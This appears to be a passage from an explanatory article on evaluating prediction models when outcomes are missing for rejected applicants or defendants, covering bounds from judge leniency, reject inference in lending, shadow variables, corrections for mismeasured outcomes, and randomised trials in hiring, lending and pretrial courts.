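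A simpler comparison uses only applicants whom the company interviewed, so it needs no estimates for people whose outcomes are missing. It covers cases where the ordinary model disagreed with a model of the screeners' preferences. The company hired 17% to 20% of the people whom the ordinary model rated higher and 5% to 8% of those whom the model of screeners' preferences rated higher. The evidence that the screeners predicted hiring poorly is therefore strong, but the exact size of the models' advantage across all applicants is uncertain.

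The exploring model also could not explore freely, because the study used old records. If it chose 50 theatre graduates and the company had interviewed only five of them, it could learn from only those five. The company would have to interview the people the model picks to find out how it would perform in practice.

All of these results concern who got hired, not how well they worked. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had performance ratings. In this small group, the models' scores were somewhat more closely related to ratings and promotions than the screeners' preferences were, but many of the relationships were not statistically significant. Li and colleagues acknowledge that managers' biases may affect hiring decisions and describe their study as a test of whether models can better serve the company's own preferences.

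### Ranges instead of single estimates

Researchers who accept a range as the answer don't have to assume that judges rank people similarly or that a trend continues in a straight line. In the two-judge example, 126 of the lenient judge's 1,000 defendants missed court and 100 stayed in jail. If none of those 100 would have missed court, the rate for everyone is 12.6%, and if all of them would have, it is 22.6%. The strict judge's cases give a wider range, from 7% to 37%. Because the two caseloads are alike, the true rate must lie within both ranges, which puts it between 12.6% and 22.6%.

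In general, for any judge and any type of defendant:

share who go free and miss court ≤ share who would miss court if all went free ≤ share who go free and miss court + share in jail

Rambachan and colleagues calculate these limits separately for people with different recorded features, then combine the judges by taking the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. This can narrow the range considerably, because a judge who is strict overall may be the most lenient one towards older defendants accused of theft, for example. The method still requires that judges are assigned by chance and affect the outcome only through release. The researchers then use the limits on risk to derive limits on a model's error rates.

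Lenders can rarely use differences in leniency this way. Coots and colleagues audited an online platform whose software made every decision, so there were no strict and lenient loan officers to compare. Some researchers have instead used banking regulations that changed at different times in different American states. Without a natural experiment of this kind, researchers have to assume how much the people missing from the records differ from those in them.

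Rambachan and colleagues studied 372,346 applications for personal loans from Commonwealth Bank of Australia, about a third of which led to a loan. One credit score they examined would have an AUC of 0.637 if applicants without a loan would have defaulted as often as similar applicants with one. If those without a loan were up to 1.5 times as likely to default, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705. The bank's records are not enough to determine whether 1.5 is a reasonable limit.

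Sometimes an auditor can reach a firm conclusion without assuming anything about the people whose outcomes are missing. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) consider whether an organisation could replace its algorithm with one that makes fewer mistakes for each of two groups without treating the groups less equally. They measure equality by comparing the share of each group that receives a given decision, which does not require any outcomes. To compare mistakes, they use the hardest case for any rival algorithm, in which the current one is right about everyone whose outcome is missing.

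Suppose that, within one group, a rival algorithm makes 60 fewer mistakes than the current one on people with recorded outcomes, and disagrees with it about 40 people whose outcomes are missing. Even if the rival is wrong about all 40, it makes 20 fewer mistakes overall. If the same is true of the other group, the organisation can be sure that the rival is more accurate for both, whatever the missing outcomes are. But if the rival disagrees about 80 people with missing outcomes, the organisation can't tell from the data which algorithm is more accurate. Liu, Molinari and Velez prove that if any rival passes this test, there is a single algorithm that improves on the current one whatever the missing outcomes are. They have not yet applied the method to real data.

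### Outcomes recorded wrongly

Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers shows what the records would have contained if the strict ones had been more lenient. The result is misleading if those records would have been misleading. At the company that Li and colleagues studied, chance determined which screener read an application, but this did not remove prejudice among the interviewers who later decided whom to hire. An applicant they rejected unfairly counts as a failed interview, whoever the screener was.

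The two districts with unequal policing show the same problem with arrests. Suppose each district has a lenient judge who releases 200 more people than a strict colleague, and 40 of those 200 reoffend. Police detect half of the reoffenders in A and a quarter in B. Comparing the judges therefore gives 20 extra arrests in A and 10 in B, or arrest rates of 10% and 5%. People in A look twice as dangerous, even though cases were assigned at random, the judges ranked defendants identically, and they affected the outcome only through release.

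Kleinberg and colleagues' main results mostly avoid this problem because courts record who misses a hearing. Their results for rearrest have the problem, and so would any range calculated from arrests. Suppose the 126 people in the two-judge example had been arrested for new crimes instead of missing court, and police had caught only half of the reoffenders. Then 252 of the 900 people whom the lenient judge released would have reoffended. Even without counting anyone in jail, that is 25.2% of all 1,000 defendants, which is above the upper limit of 22.6% that we get by assuming everyone in jail would have reoffended.

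## Statistical corrections that add assumptions instead of data

A lender without a natural experiment has to make assumptions about how rejected applicants would have repaid, which lenders call **reject inference**. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), some credit scorers regard it as good practice that moderately improves a model, while others attribute any benefit to chance.

### What accepted applicants leave open

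Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, half of them with strong files and half with weak ones.

| | Strong files | Weak files |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Accepted | 450 | 100 |
| Defaulted | 9 (2%) | 20 (20%) |
| Rejected, so outcome unknown | 50 | 400 |

A model trained on these records estimates a 2% chance of default for people with strong files and a 20% chance for those with weak files. If the lender treats any chance below 50% as a prediction of repayment, the model predicts that everyone will repay. It is wrong about 29 of the 550 borrowers, so it looks 94.7% accurate.

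The records are compatible with the model's error rate for all 1,000 applicants being much lower or much higher. If every rejected applicant would have repaid, the model is wrong about 29 people, or 2.9%. If every one of them would have defaulted, it is wrong about 479, or 47.9%.

### Reweighting and imputation

The lender can reweight the accepted applicants, as Li and colleagues did with job applicants who got an interview. Each borrower with a weak file counts as five people, because the lender accepted 100 of 500 such applicants, and each borrower with a strong file counts as 1.1. The 29 errors then become 110, and the estimated error rate for all applicants is 11%, about twice the rate among borrowers.

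This is correct if people with the same file default equally often whether or not the lender accepts them. But a loan officer may have picked the 100 most promising people with weak files, using impressions that nobody recorded. If 40% of the rejected people with weak files would have defaulted, the true error rate is 19%.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, develop a modern version of reweighting for testing a model before an organisation uses it somewhere new. It also predicts how wrong the model will be for each type of person, which makes the estimate less dependent on the weights. It needs four assumptions:

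- Among people with the same recorded features, whether an outcome is on file has nothing to do with what the outcome is.
- People with the same features have the same risk in the old and new populations.
- Every type of person has some chance of having a recorded outcome.
- No type of person is vastly more common in the new population than in the old one.

Ulichney and Coston note that researchers cannot directly test the first two assumptions with the data and can only partly test the third. In experiments with intensive care records, their method estimated a model's error in the new population better than methods that dealt with only missing outcomes or only a changed population.

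A lender can also fill in the missing outcomes with guesses (imputation) and train a new model on everyone. Open Risk Manual's *Reject Inference* describes a version called augmentation, in which the lender scores the rejected applicants with its existing model and labels them good or bad according to a cut-off. In the example, if the lender uses a cut-off of 50%, it labels all 400 rejected people with weak files as repaying, and the default rate for weak files falls from 20% to 4%. If it uses 15%, it labels all 400 as defaulting, and the rate rises to 84%.

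Fuzzy augmentation avoids this by counting each of the 400 people as 20% of a default and 80% of a repayment. The default rate for weak files stays at 20%, so the new model makes the same predictions as the old one, although it seems to be based on 1,000 outcomes instead of 550.

Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025) point out in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* that such methods often assume rejected applicants behave like accepted ones, even though the two groups may differ. Their own method labels only the rejected applicants who most resemble accepted ones. This avoids the least reliable guesses but leaves out the people the lender knows least about. A later version of the work, *Balancing Performance and Inclusion*, reports a trade-off between ordinary predictive accuracy and performance on a measure designed for reject inference.

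### Selection models and shadow variables

A selection model is meant to correct for what the loan officer noticed but did not record. Banasik and Crook (2005), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection*, explain that many researchers trace the need for reject inference to a missing variable that links acceptance with repayment. The model therefore has one equation for acceptance and another for repayment, and their unexplained parts can be correlated. If people whom the lender accepted despite poor files repay unusually well, the lender probably saw something good in them, and the people it rejected are probably worse risks than their files suggest.

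To estimate that correlation, researchers can assume that the unexplained parts follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve, but they cannot use the records of accepted applicants to check that assumption for rejected ones. Without that assumption, they need a variable that enters only one of the equations, such as a judge's leniency, which affects whether defendants go free but not how they would behave. A **shadow variable** instead predicts repayment but does not affect acceptance among people who have the same file and would repay equally well.

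Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical files except for one yes-or-no question on the form, which the lender ignored.

| Answer | Applicants | Accepted and repaid | Accepted and defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 500 | 225 | 10 |
| No | 500 | 175 | 30 |

The recorded default rate is 40 out of 440, or 9%. Let each borrower who repaid stand for u applicants who would repay, and each borrower who defaulted for v applicants who would default. Because the lender ignored the answer, u and v are the same in both rows:

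225u + 10v = 500

175u + 30v = 500

The only solution is u = 2 and v = 5. The lender therefore accepted half of the people who would repay and a fifth of those who would default. Of the 1,000 applicants, 40 × 5 = 200 would default, so the true default rate is 20%, more than double the recorded rate.

The method fails if the answer doesn't predict repayment. If both rows showed 200 repayments and 20 defaults, the two equations would be identical, and any true default rate from 4% to 60% would fit. It also fails if the lender used the answer, because each row would then need its own u and v, and two equations cannot determine four unknowns.

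### Why a good scorecard leaves no shadow variable

A lender that wants to avoid defaults has good reason to use any characteristic that predicts them. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) proves this for a lender that accepts people according to a scorecard, a formula that gives points for an applicant's characteristics. The proof assumes that the scorecard is the best predictor of default among formulas of its kind. If a characteristic improves the prediction, the scorecard must use it, so a change in that characteristic changes the score and the chance of acceptance. A shadow variable must not affect the chance of acceptance. Any characteristic that the scorecard ignores would not have improved the prediction.

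There are exceptions. The scorecard may predict a different outcome from the one the researcher is studying, such as default within one year instead of three, or the lender may have built it for a different population. The scorecard may also be unable to represent how a characteristic relates to the outcome. If the youngest and oldest applicants default most but the scorecard can only add or subtract points in proportion to age, the curved part of the relationship can serve as a shadow variable.

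In Bücker's simulation, the part of a characteristic's effect that the scorecard could not represent worked well for this purpose, but the rest was useless however small it was. To recognise such a curve, though, researchers need to know how default depends on age among all applicants, which is what they were trying to find out. Bücker leaves open whether this problem can be avoided.

The proof assumes that anything else affecting acceptance is unrelated to repayment. If so, accepted and rejected applicants with the same file would default equally often, and reweighting would be enough wherever the lender had accepted some people of each type. A shadow variable is needed when a loan officer also uses her own impressions, a case the proof does not strictly cover. The difficulty will usually remain even then, because her decisions would still depend on the scorecard's characteristics unless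 her impressions happened to offset their effect.

### A German bank's missing variable

Bücker's main example is a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit. It accepted 4,000 of them, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. He and two colleagues had published a correction for these data in 2013, using months at the current address as the shadow variable. Of the 13 characteristics on the bank's scorecard, that one had the least significant effect on acceptance.

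In the new paper, Bücker reproduced the old results almost exactly and then checked whether the variable predicted repayment, which the original analysis had not done. The variable scored 0.33 on a scale where researchers usually want at least 10. Four of the 13 characteristics had no statistically significant effect on acceptance, but none of those four scored above 3.0 for predicting repayment. Only the credit bureau score passed 10, and it was also the third-strongest influence on acceptance.

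The 2013 estimate implied that, among applicants with the same characteristics, the odds of acceptance were about 939 times as high for those who would repay as for those who would default. Bücker's recalculated 95% range runs from 1.6 to about 630,000, so the bank's ability to recognise good borrowers from information not on the form may have been anywhere from slight to almost perfect. He warns that even this range relies on an approximation that may not hold when the shadow variable is so weak.

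Reweighting does badly on the same data. The bank accepted 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones, so a few new borrowers represent very many rejected applicants, and one accepted applicant counts as 307 people. The weighted data contain about as much information as 342 equally weighted applications. Dropping the new customers makes the weights much more even, but the bank needs a correction most for those customers.

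For the existing customers, Bücker also tried a milder assumption, that among people with the same characteristics, the bank was at most 1.65 times as likely to accept those who would repay as those who would default. Nine of the scorecard's coefficients had been statistically significant among accepted borrowers. Under this assumption, and after allowing for sampling error, only the coefficient for the lowest credit bureau class was certain to keep its sign.

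### LendingClub's rejected applicants

LendingClub, an American lending platform, published data on declined applications as well as funded ones. Of the 1,839,397 applications Bücker had for 2014, the platform funded 223,102. All six characteristics he could examine affected acceptance, so none qualified as a shadow variable. The credit score affected acceptance about five times as strongly as it predicted repayment, partly because LendingClub had a minimum score. The lowest score among funded loans was 662, and two-thirds of the declined applications were below that.

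Reweighting also fails when a lender sets a minimum score, because there are no borrowers below it to represent the applicants who were turned down. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) examines 390,644 LendingClub applications from 2012, including 53,367 loans with known outcomes. The recorded score was below 660 in 180,903 of the applications, and none of those led to a loan. Any default rate for these applicants has to be extrapolated from borrowers with higher scores.

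Mansouri compared three models that predict default by their errors on their worst 5% of predictions. The error for each person was the squared difference between the predicted chance of default and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment). Among accepted borrowers, a logistic regression that gave extra weight to defaults did best, with an average error of 0.661 in the worst 5%. Mansouri then estimated the errors for all applicants, assuming that rejected people would default as often as the extended pattern implied. The same model's error rose to 0.813, making it the worst of the three, behind gradient boosting (0.733) and an ordinary logistic regression (0.805).

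This result shows that a ranking of models based on accepted borrowers can change when the other applicants are included. It doesn't prove that gradient boosting is best for LendingClub, because nearly half of the applicants were in the group with no loans, and the platform had recorded some details differently for declined applications. The measure also favors cautious forecasts. A forecast of 50% for everyone would always have an error of 0.25, which is lower than the worst-case error of any of the three models, but it wouldn't help a lender choose borrowers.

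Mansouri's method can assume a limit on how much the odds of default differ between rejected applicants and similar accepted ones, instead of assuming that the two groups behave alike. In the example with strong and weak files, accepted applicants with weak files have a 20% default rate, or odds of 1 to 4. If the odds for rejected applicants with weak files are between half and double that, their default rate is between 11% and 33%. Applying the same limit to strong files puts the model's error rate for all 1,000 applicants between 7.4% and 16.4%. That range is much narrower than 2.9% to 47.9%, but the lender has to justify the limit with evidence from outside its records.

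Mansouri tested the effect of a wrong limit on LendingClub loans with known outcomes. He hid about 55% of the outcomes so that the odds of default differed by up to a factor of three between hidden and visible cases. When the method assumed no difference, it ranked the models in all 120 comparisons and got 16 wrong. With the correct limit of three on this difference, it made no mistakes in the 60 comparisons that used the worst 5% of predictions, but it left 23 of those comparisons undecided. For every tested limit below two, none of the estimated ranges contained the true error before Mansouri widened them for statistical uncertainty.

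### Rising accuracy, fewer defaulters caught

These problems can get worse when a lender retrains its model on the people it accepted. *The Illusion of Improvement* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2026) tested several forms of reject inference with this kind of retraining, using three lending datasets and two kinds of machine learning. Accuracy rose, but recall, the share of defaulters that a model identifies, fell sharply.

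Accuracy can rise like this because defaults become rarer in the data. If 20% of borrowers default, a model that predicts repayment for everyone is 80% accurate. If the lender becomes stricter and only 4% default, the same model is 96% accurate, though it still identifies none of the borrowers who default.

Scarone and Baeza-Yates also simulated a lender that approves a small share of the applicants it would otherwise reject and records how they repay. Judged by accuracy, these approvals looked like a mistake, but the lender got better at screening out defaulters. Approving 2% to 5% was enough to show how serious the feedback loop was.

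### Correcting for outcomes recorded wrongly

Reject inference fills in missing outcomes but assumes the recorded ones are correct. A developer who knows how common errors are in the record can change the training procedure to cancel out their effect.

Training minimises the total loss, or prediction error. Write L₁ for the loss on a prediction if the person really has the target outcome, and L₀ for the loss if not. As in the earlier noise formula, a is the record's false positive rate and b is its false negative rate. The corrected losses are

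if the record shows the outcome: ((1 − a) × L₁ − b × L₀) / (1 − a − b)

if it does not: ((1 − b) × L₀ − a × L₁) / (1 − a − b)

In district A, police never arrest an innocent person and miss half of the reoffenders, so a = 0 and b = 0.5. Each arrest contributes 2L₁ − L₀, and everyone else contributes L₀. An arrest counts as two reoffenders, the person arrested and one whom police missed. The missed reoffender is recorded as law-abiding, so the −L₀ cancels that person's contribution. With 100 arrests among 1,000 people, the total is 200L₁ + 800L₀, the same total a developer would get from the true outcomes.

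*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) extends this to cases where the decision changes the outcome, the record or both. It uses separate error rates for people who received each decision and reweights each group to resemble the whole population. The reweighting again assumes that the data include all the relevant information decision-makers had.

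To show why one pair of error rates may not be enough, they returned to the data on medical spending and illness released by Obermeyer and colleagues. Among patients without high medical need, 37% of those outside the extra-care programme had costs high enough to wrongly indicate such need, compared with 64% of those enrolled in it. Closer supervision in the programme may have led to more treatment and higher bills, or doctors may have tended to enrol patients whose care was already going to be expensive.

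### Where the error rates could come from

The recorded rate rises in a straight line with the true rate if everyone shares the same a and b, and two known points are enough to fix a line. Guerdan and colleagues list several sources for these points:

- **People who certainly don't have the target outcome.** Any positive records among them are false, which gives a. A highly accurate medical test could identify such people.
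- **People who certainly have it.** The share that the record misses gives b. Patients with a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy are an example.
- **The true rate in the whole population**, for instance from a study of undiagnosed heart attacks or a survey of crime.
- **A direct estimate of a or b** from earlier research.

The two points must provide different information. Knowing *a* and having a group without the outcome is not enough, because both give the same end of the line.

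The correction can also fail if it wrongly assumes that everyone shares the same error rates. Suppose a developer combines the two districts with unequal detection, knows that police make no false arrests, and learns from a perfect survey that 20% of people reoffend. The overall arrest rate is 7.5%, so the developer concludes that police detect 37.5% of reoffenders in each district. The corrected predictions are 26.7% in A and 13.3% in B. Their average is right, but A looks twice as dangerous as B even though 20% of people reoffend in both. Removing that error requires a separate survey result for each district.

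Estimating the error rates can also introduce new mistakes. Guerdan and colleagues tested their method on simulated data where they knew the truth. The table shows how often different models, all of which took account of the decision, predicted the target correctly. A model trained on the target itself was right about 77% of the time.

| False positives (a) | Missed cases (b) | No correction for recording errors | Corrected, with estimated rates | Corrected, with true rates |
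|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 51% | 69% | 74% |
| 10% | 30% | 68% | 66% | 73% |
| 20% | 20% | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| 30% | 10% | 68% | 68% | 74% |
| 40% | 0% | 62% | 65% | 75% |

The correction helped most when the record missed many cases but contained no false ones, which is roughly the situation with arrests. When the two kinds of error were equally common, the correction made predictions worse, even when it used the true error rates. Equally common errors don't move the 50% cut-off, so there was little to correct. The simulation also included people who were certain to have the outcome and people who were certain not to. This helped in estimating the error rates, but real data may not include such people.

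### Measurement models

A developer who has only a rough idea of the error rates can use a Bayesian measurement model, which treats the true outcome as unknown and describes how it produces the record. The developer states a range of plausible values, called a prior, for each unknown rate, and the model combines these priors with the data.

Enough data will normally outweigh a prior, but here some of the prior's influence remains no matter how much data is collected. Suppose a developer believes that police in district A detect between 40% and 60% of reoffenders. If the arrest rate is 10%, this belief implies a reoffending rate between 16.7% and 25%. More arrest records will make the estimate of the arrest rate more precise, but the range for reoffending will stay almost as wide.

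Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, apply this approach to diabetes. Surveys record whether a doctor has diagnosed someone, not whether the person has the disease. In their model, everyone has an unobserved level of severity. People above one threshold have diabetes, but they receive a diagnosis only above a higher threshold, which is higher still for people without health insurance. The researchers adjusted for this gap using public health studies of how common diabetes is. Their predictions were more accurate than those of a model trained on diagnoses alone and treated insured and uninsured people more equally.

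Mikhaeil and colleagues also return to Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' simulated example of neighbourhoods and arrests, in which leaving out the neighbourhood improved predictions of crime. A measurement model that kept the neighbourhood predicted crime even better, because it could separate the effect of policing from the effect of offending. But the model needed strong prior knowledge of how offending varies with people's features and how strongly offending affects arrests, which the researchers had because the data were simulated. Mikhaeil and colleagues stress that their examples are not case studies. Where such knowledge is limited, they recommend varying the uncertain values to see how much the predictions change.

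That knowledge is limited for real arrests. The earlier estimate was 17 arrests per 100 violent crimes by Black offenders, but sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 7 to 27. A developer using the estimate could therefore take each arrest to stand for anywhere from four to fourteen crimes.

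## Experiments that accept people a model would reject

A lender can find out how rejected applicants would repay by lending to some of them and tracking their repayments. If it picks them at random, they will differ from the other rejected applicants only by chance, even in traits a loan officer noticed but did not record. Reweighting cannot correct for differences in those unrecorded traits.

In the earlier example, a lender turned down 400 people with weak files and 50 with strong ones. From its records, the lender could tell only that the model's error rate for all 1,000 applicants was between 2.9% and 47.9%. Suppose the lender now lends to 100 of the 400, chosen at random, and 40 default. The default rate among all 400 is then probably between 30% and 50%. The model predicted that everyone would repay, so its error rate for all applicants is between about 15% and 28%, whatever the 50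 people with strong files would have done.

### What a small lending trial costs

The price of this information is the money lost on bad loans. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, use a formula for the profit on a loan that simplifies to

expected profit = A × (1 + i) × (1 − PD × LGD) − A

A is the amount lent, i is the interest, PD is the chance of default, and LGD is the share of the debt the lender loses in a default. The calculation uses an assumed average loan of $375 and interest of 17.33%, based on American figures for small consumer loans. If the lender loses half the debt in each default, it breaks even when about 30% of borrowers default. At a default rate of 40%, it loses $23 per loan.

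The number of loans needed depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a margin of error m (at 95% confidence) and a default rate p, it is about 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m². If p is 40%:

| Margin of error | Loans needed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 93 | $2,100 |
| 5 percentage points | 369 | $8,500 |
| 3 percentage points | 1,025 | $23,600 |

Estimating the average default rate for all rejected applicants is therefore fairly cheap, but comparing groups takes more loans. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between default rates of 40% and 30%, the lender needs about 356 loans in each group. The trial may also pay for itself. If fewer than 30% of the rejected applicants default, the lender has been turning away profitable customers.

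### A random sample from a Spanish lender

Few lenders have run such a trial and let researchers use the results. Monedo, an online lender, made small loans in Spain between 2013 and 2019, and gave 1,967 of them to a random sample of applicants it had not scored. Of these, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the 39,579 borrowers who had passed its scoring. Kozodoi and colleagues put Monedo's usual acceptance rate at 20% to 40%. If the random sample represents all applicants, between 73% and 84% of those Monedo rejected would have fallen that far behind.

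Kozodoi and colleagues, three of whom worked at Monedo during the study, trained a model on accepted borrowers. They estimated the model's performance in several ways and compared each estimate with its actual performance on the random sample. The table shows the typical error of three methods. The last column gives the error in estimating the default rate if the lender accepted the 20% to 40% of applicants the model rated safest.

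| Method | Error in AUC | Error in default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Test on accepted borrowers only | 0.123 | 3.6 points |
| Reweight accepted borrowers | 0.128 | 3.2 points |
| Draw outcomes for rejected applicants | 0.011 | 1.3 points |

The third method, the researchers' own, uses an existing score to estimate how likely each rejected applicant was to default, then draws an outcome at random. Someone with a 70% chance of defaulting counts as a defaulter in about 70% of the draws, and the final estimate is an average over many draws. The method removed 91% of the error in the AUC and 63% of the error in the default rate. The result may not carry over to other lenders, because the method depends on how good the existing scores are, and a lender without a random sample can't check that.

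Correcting the model achieved less. The uncorrected model had an AUC of 0.798 on the random sample. Reweighting raised it to 0.804, and the researchers' own method, which labels only selected rejected applicants, raised it to 0.817. Labelling every rejected applicant as a defaulter lowered it to 0.668. Only four of the nine corrections they tried did better overall than ignoring rejected applicants. In a simulation where they knew everyone's outcome, their method closed about a quarter of the gap in default rates between a model trained on accepted applicants and one trained on everyone.

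The files contain only 18,047 rejected applicants, less than a third of the number that an acceptance rate of 40% would imply. Even if all 18,047 had defaulted, the overall default rate would have been 58%, not 66%. Either many rejected applicants are missing from the files or the random sample came from a riskier period.

### A lender that accepted almost everyone

A British credit provider had earlier collected such data without a lottery. During part of 1997, it accepted almost everyone who applied, 12,208 people in all, to learn what its applicants were like, and it recorded whom it would normally have rejected. Crook and Banasik (2002), in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, could therefore hide the outcomes of those people, build a model from the rest, and check it on everyone. They counted an account as bad if the provider sent it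 for debt recovery within a year, which happened to 35% of applicants.

They also simulated a much stricter lender. They used a score built from the Scottish applicants to sort the 9,668 English and Welsh applicants into five equal groups, and treated only the safest fifth as accepted. The table shows the AUC of each model.

| | Usual rule | Safest fifth accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on accepted, tested on accepted | 0.793 | 0.865 |
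| Trained on accepted, tested on all | 0.782 | 0.782 |
| Trained on accepted with reweighting, tested on all | 0.777 | 0.737 |
| Trained on all, tested on all | 0.784 | 0.805 |

Crook and Banasik call the difference between the first two rows "accept analysis delusion". For the strict lender, the model correctly classified 89% of accepted applicants but 70% of all applicants. Reweighting made the models worse. Banasik and Crook describe other experiments with the same sample similarly, and report only modest room for improvement.

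Most of the strict lender's shortfall came from a badly placed cut-off. Only 11% of its accepted applicants defaulted, so the model predicted far too few defaults among the rest. When Crook and Banasik moved the cut-off to match the true number of defaulters among all applicants, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 72.6%, close to the 73.5% of a model trained on everyone. The only extra figure the lender would need is the default rate among all applicants, which it could estimate from a few hundred loans to randomly chosen applicants.

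A lender could also make a trial cheaper by accepting more people from the middle of the five groups and fewer from the riskiest. The groups' default rates were 11%, 19%, 34%, 47% and 55%. On the loan terms used earlier, the lender would expect to lose $11 on each loan to someone in the middle group and $56 on each loan to someone in the riskiest. It would give each person accepted from the riskiest group more weight in the analysis to make up for their smaller number. Everyone must still have some chance of acceptance, or the lender will learn nothing about the people it leaves out.

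### Interviews for candidates whom screeners rejected

A company can run a similar experiment by interviewing people whom its screeners would turn down. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, reports one at a large company hiring software engineers. The company trained an algorithm on past applications to predict who would receive a job offer. Over about a year, the algorithm scored about 40,000 applicants and approved about 800 whose estimated chance of an offer was at least 10%. These 800 were randomly assigned, with even odds, to either a guaranteed interview or the usual human screening. Interviewers did not know about the experiment.

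Screeners left to themselves interviewed about half of the applicants whom the algorithm had approved. The guarantee raised that share by 30 percentage points, and most of the remaining applicants withdrew. If the coin flip produced two groups of 400, the guarantee led to about 120 extra interviews with people whom screeners would have rejected. As with lenient and strict judges, subtracting one group's results from the other's shows how these people did:

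- **Interviews.** About 37% passed and received an offer. They were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom the algorithm and the screeners both chose.
- **Offers.** About 87% accepted. The draft puts their advantage over other candidates at 18% in one place and about 15% in another.
- **Work.** Those hired added and deleted more lines of code per day, by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. If output follows a bell curve, that would move an average programmer to somewhere between the 58th and 66th percentiles.

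Only the last of these results concerns the job itself, and by the figures above it rests on just under 40 extra hires. Lines of code are also a crude measure, since a good programmer may solve a problem with fewer. But colleagues reviewed every contribution and the company did not reward people for the number of lines, so employees had little reason to inflate their count.

The experiment gives much better evidence about these candidates than reweighting old records could, because the company interviewed them. Many lacked elite degrees, referrals or previous experience. But the experiment guaranteed interviews only to applicants the algorithm had approved, so it could not reveal whether the algorithm and the screeners both undervalued some kind of applicant.

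Keeping the algorithm's choices secret from interviewers also mattered. When Cowgill told screeners that the algorithm had approved a candidate, they agreed in 85% of cases where the candidate had not withdrawn. Without that information, they agreed in only 60%. If interviewers had deferred to the algorithm in the same way, its picks would have passed more often even if they were no better.

### Interviews by AI

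More recent experiments have randomised other parts of hiring. For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The firm randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. The main comparison covers the 53,660 applications that the firm assigned directly to a human or an AI, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems.

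Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of applicants in the AI group and 8.70% in the human group, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay in it for at least a month. Most of both increases came from the extra offers. Among people who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were only 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to be there a month later.

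Offers may have risen because recruiters became more generous, rather than because the AI found better workers. Recruiters did give higher scores to interviews that the AI had conducted. The retention figures are more reassuring, since a more generous standard would normally let in people who leave sooner. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended.

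This experiment randomised who asked the questions, not who got the job, so it does not show how the 90% of applicants without an offer would have performed in the job. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, another field experiment, followed applicants' later careers and found that an AI assessment predicted their success in the labour market substantially better than human recruiters did. Later careers can provide outcomes for people whom one employer rejected, but those outcomes depend on the decisions of other employers, who may share the first employer's prejudices.

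### Showing a judge the score in half of cases

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) ran what they describe as the first randomised trial of a pretrial risk score in real courts, in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* reports preliminary results for 1,891 people. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. In even-numbered cases, the judge received a printout with the person's scores on the Public Safety Assessment and a recommendation, but was free to ignore it. In odd-numbered cases, the judge decided without the printout.

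The percentages below come from the trial's published counts. A signature bond lets someone go free on a written promise to return, without paying anything.

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed a hearing | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent criminal activity | 5.2% | 6.3% |

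The printout made little difference to the judge's decisions or to what people did afterwards, but the sample is too small to rule out a change of about four points in the use of signature bonds. Some evidence suggests it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores. Imai and colleagues found no substantial effect on racial differences.

This is good evidence about the effect of showing a judge the score, which a county needs to know before it pays for one, but very weak evidence about whether the score is accurate. The judge's decisions could stay the same because the score is accurate but reflects risks the judge already recognised, or because it is useless and the judge ignores it. The judge was harsher towards people with higher scores even without the printout.

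The trial also did not randomise release. If the printout had led the judge to free many more people, researchers could have learned how those extra people behaved by comparing the two groups, as they do with lenient and strict judges. But the decisions were almost identical in both groups, so the comparison cannot show this. A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), points out that even the judge's choice of bond does not determine who goes free, and that no group of cases followed the score alone. It develops a method for comparing the judge, the judge with the score, and the score alone despite that missing group.

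A trial can also understate the effect of showing scores to judges, because a judge who sees them in half of cases may start to apply the same logic to the other half. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how a trial's design can change the effect it measures on judges' decisions.

### Who bears the cost

A court could get the missing outcomes by releasing some defendants at random, but a defendant whom a judge would have jailed might then attack someone who never agreed to take part in the experiment. Jailing people at random would be worse. Imai and colleagues describe a consensus against jailing people before trial unless the risk of release is high enough, because no court has found them guilty. It also wouldn't provide the missing outcomes, since jail prevents the behaviour that the researchers want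 to observe. Refusing loans at random to people who qualify wouldn't help either, because the lender would lose outcomes that it would otherwise have recorded.

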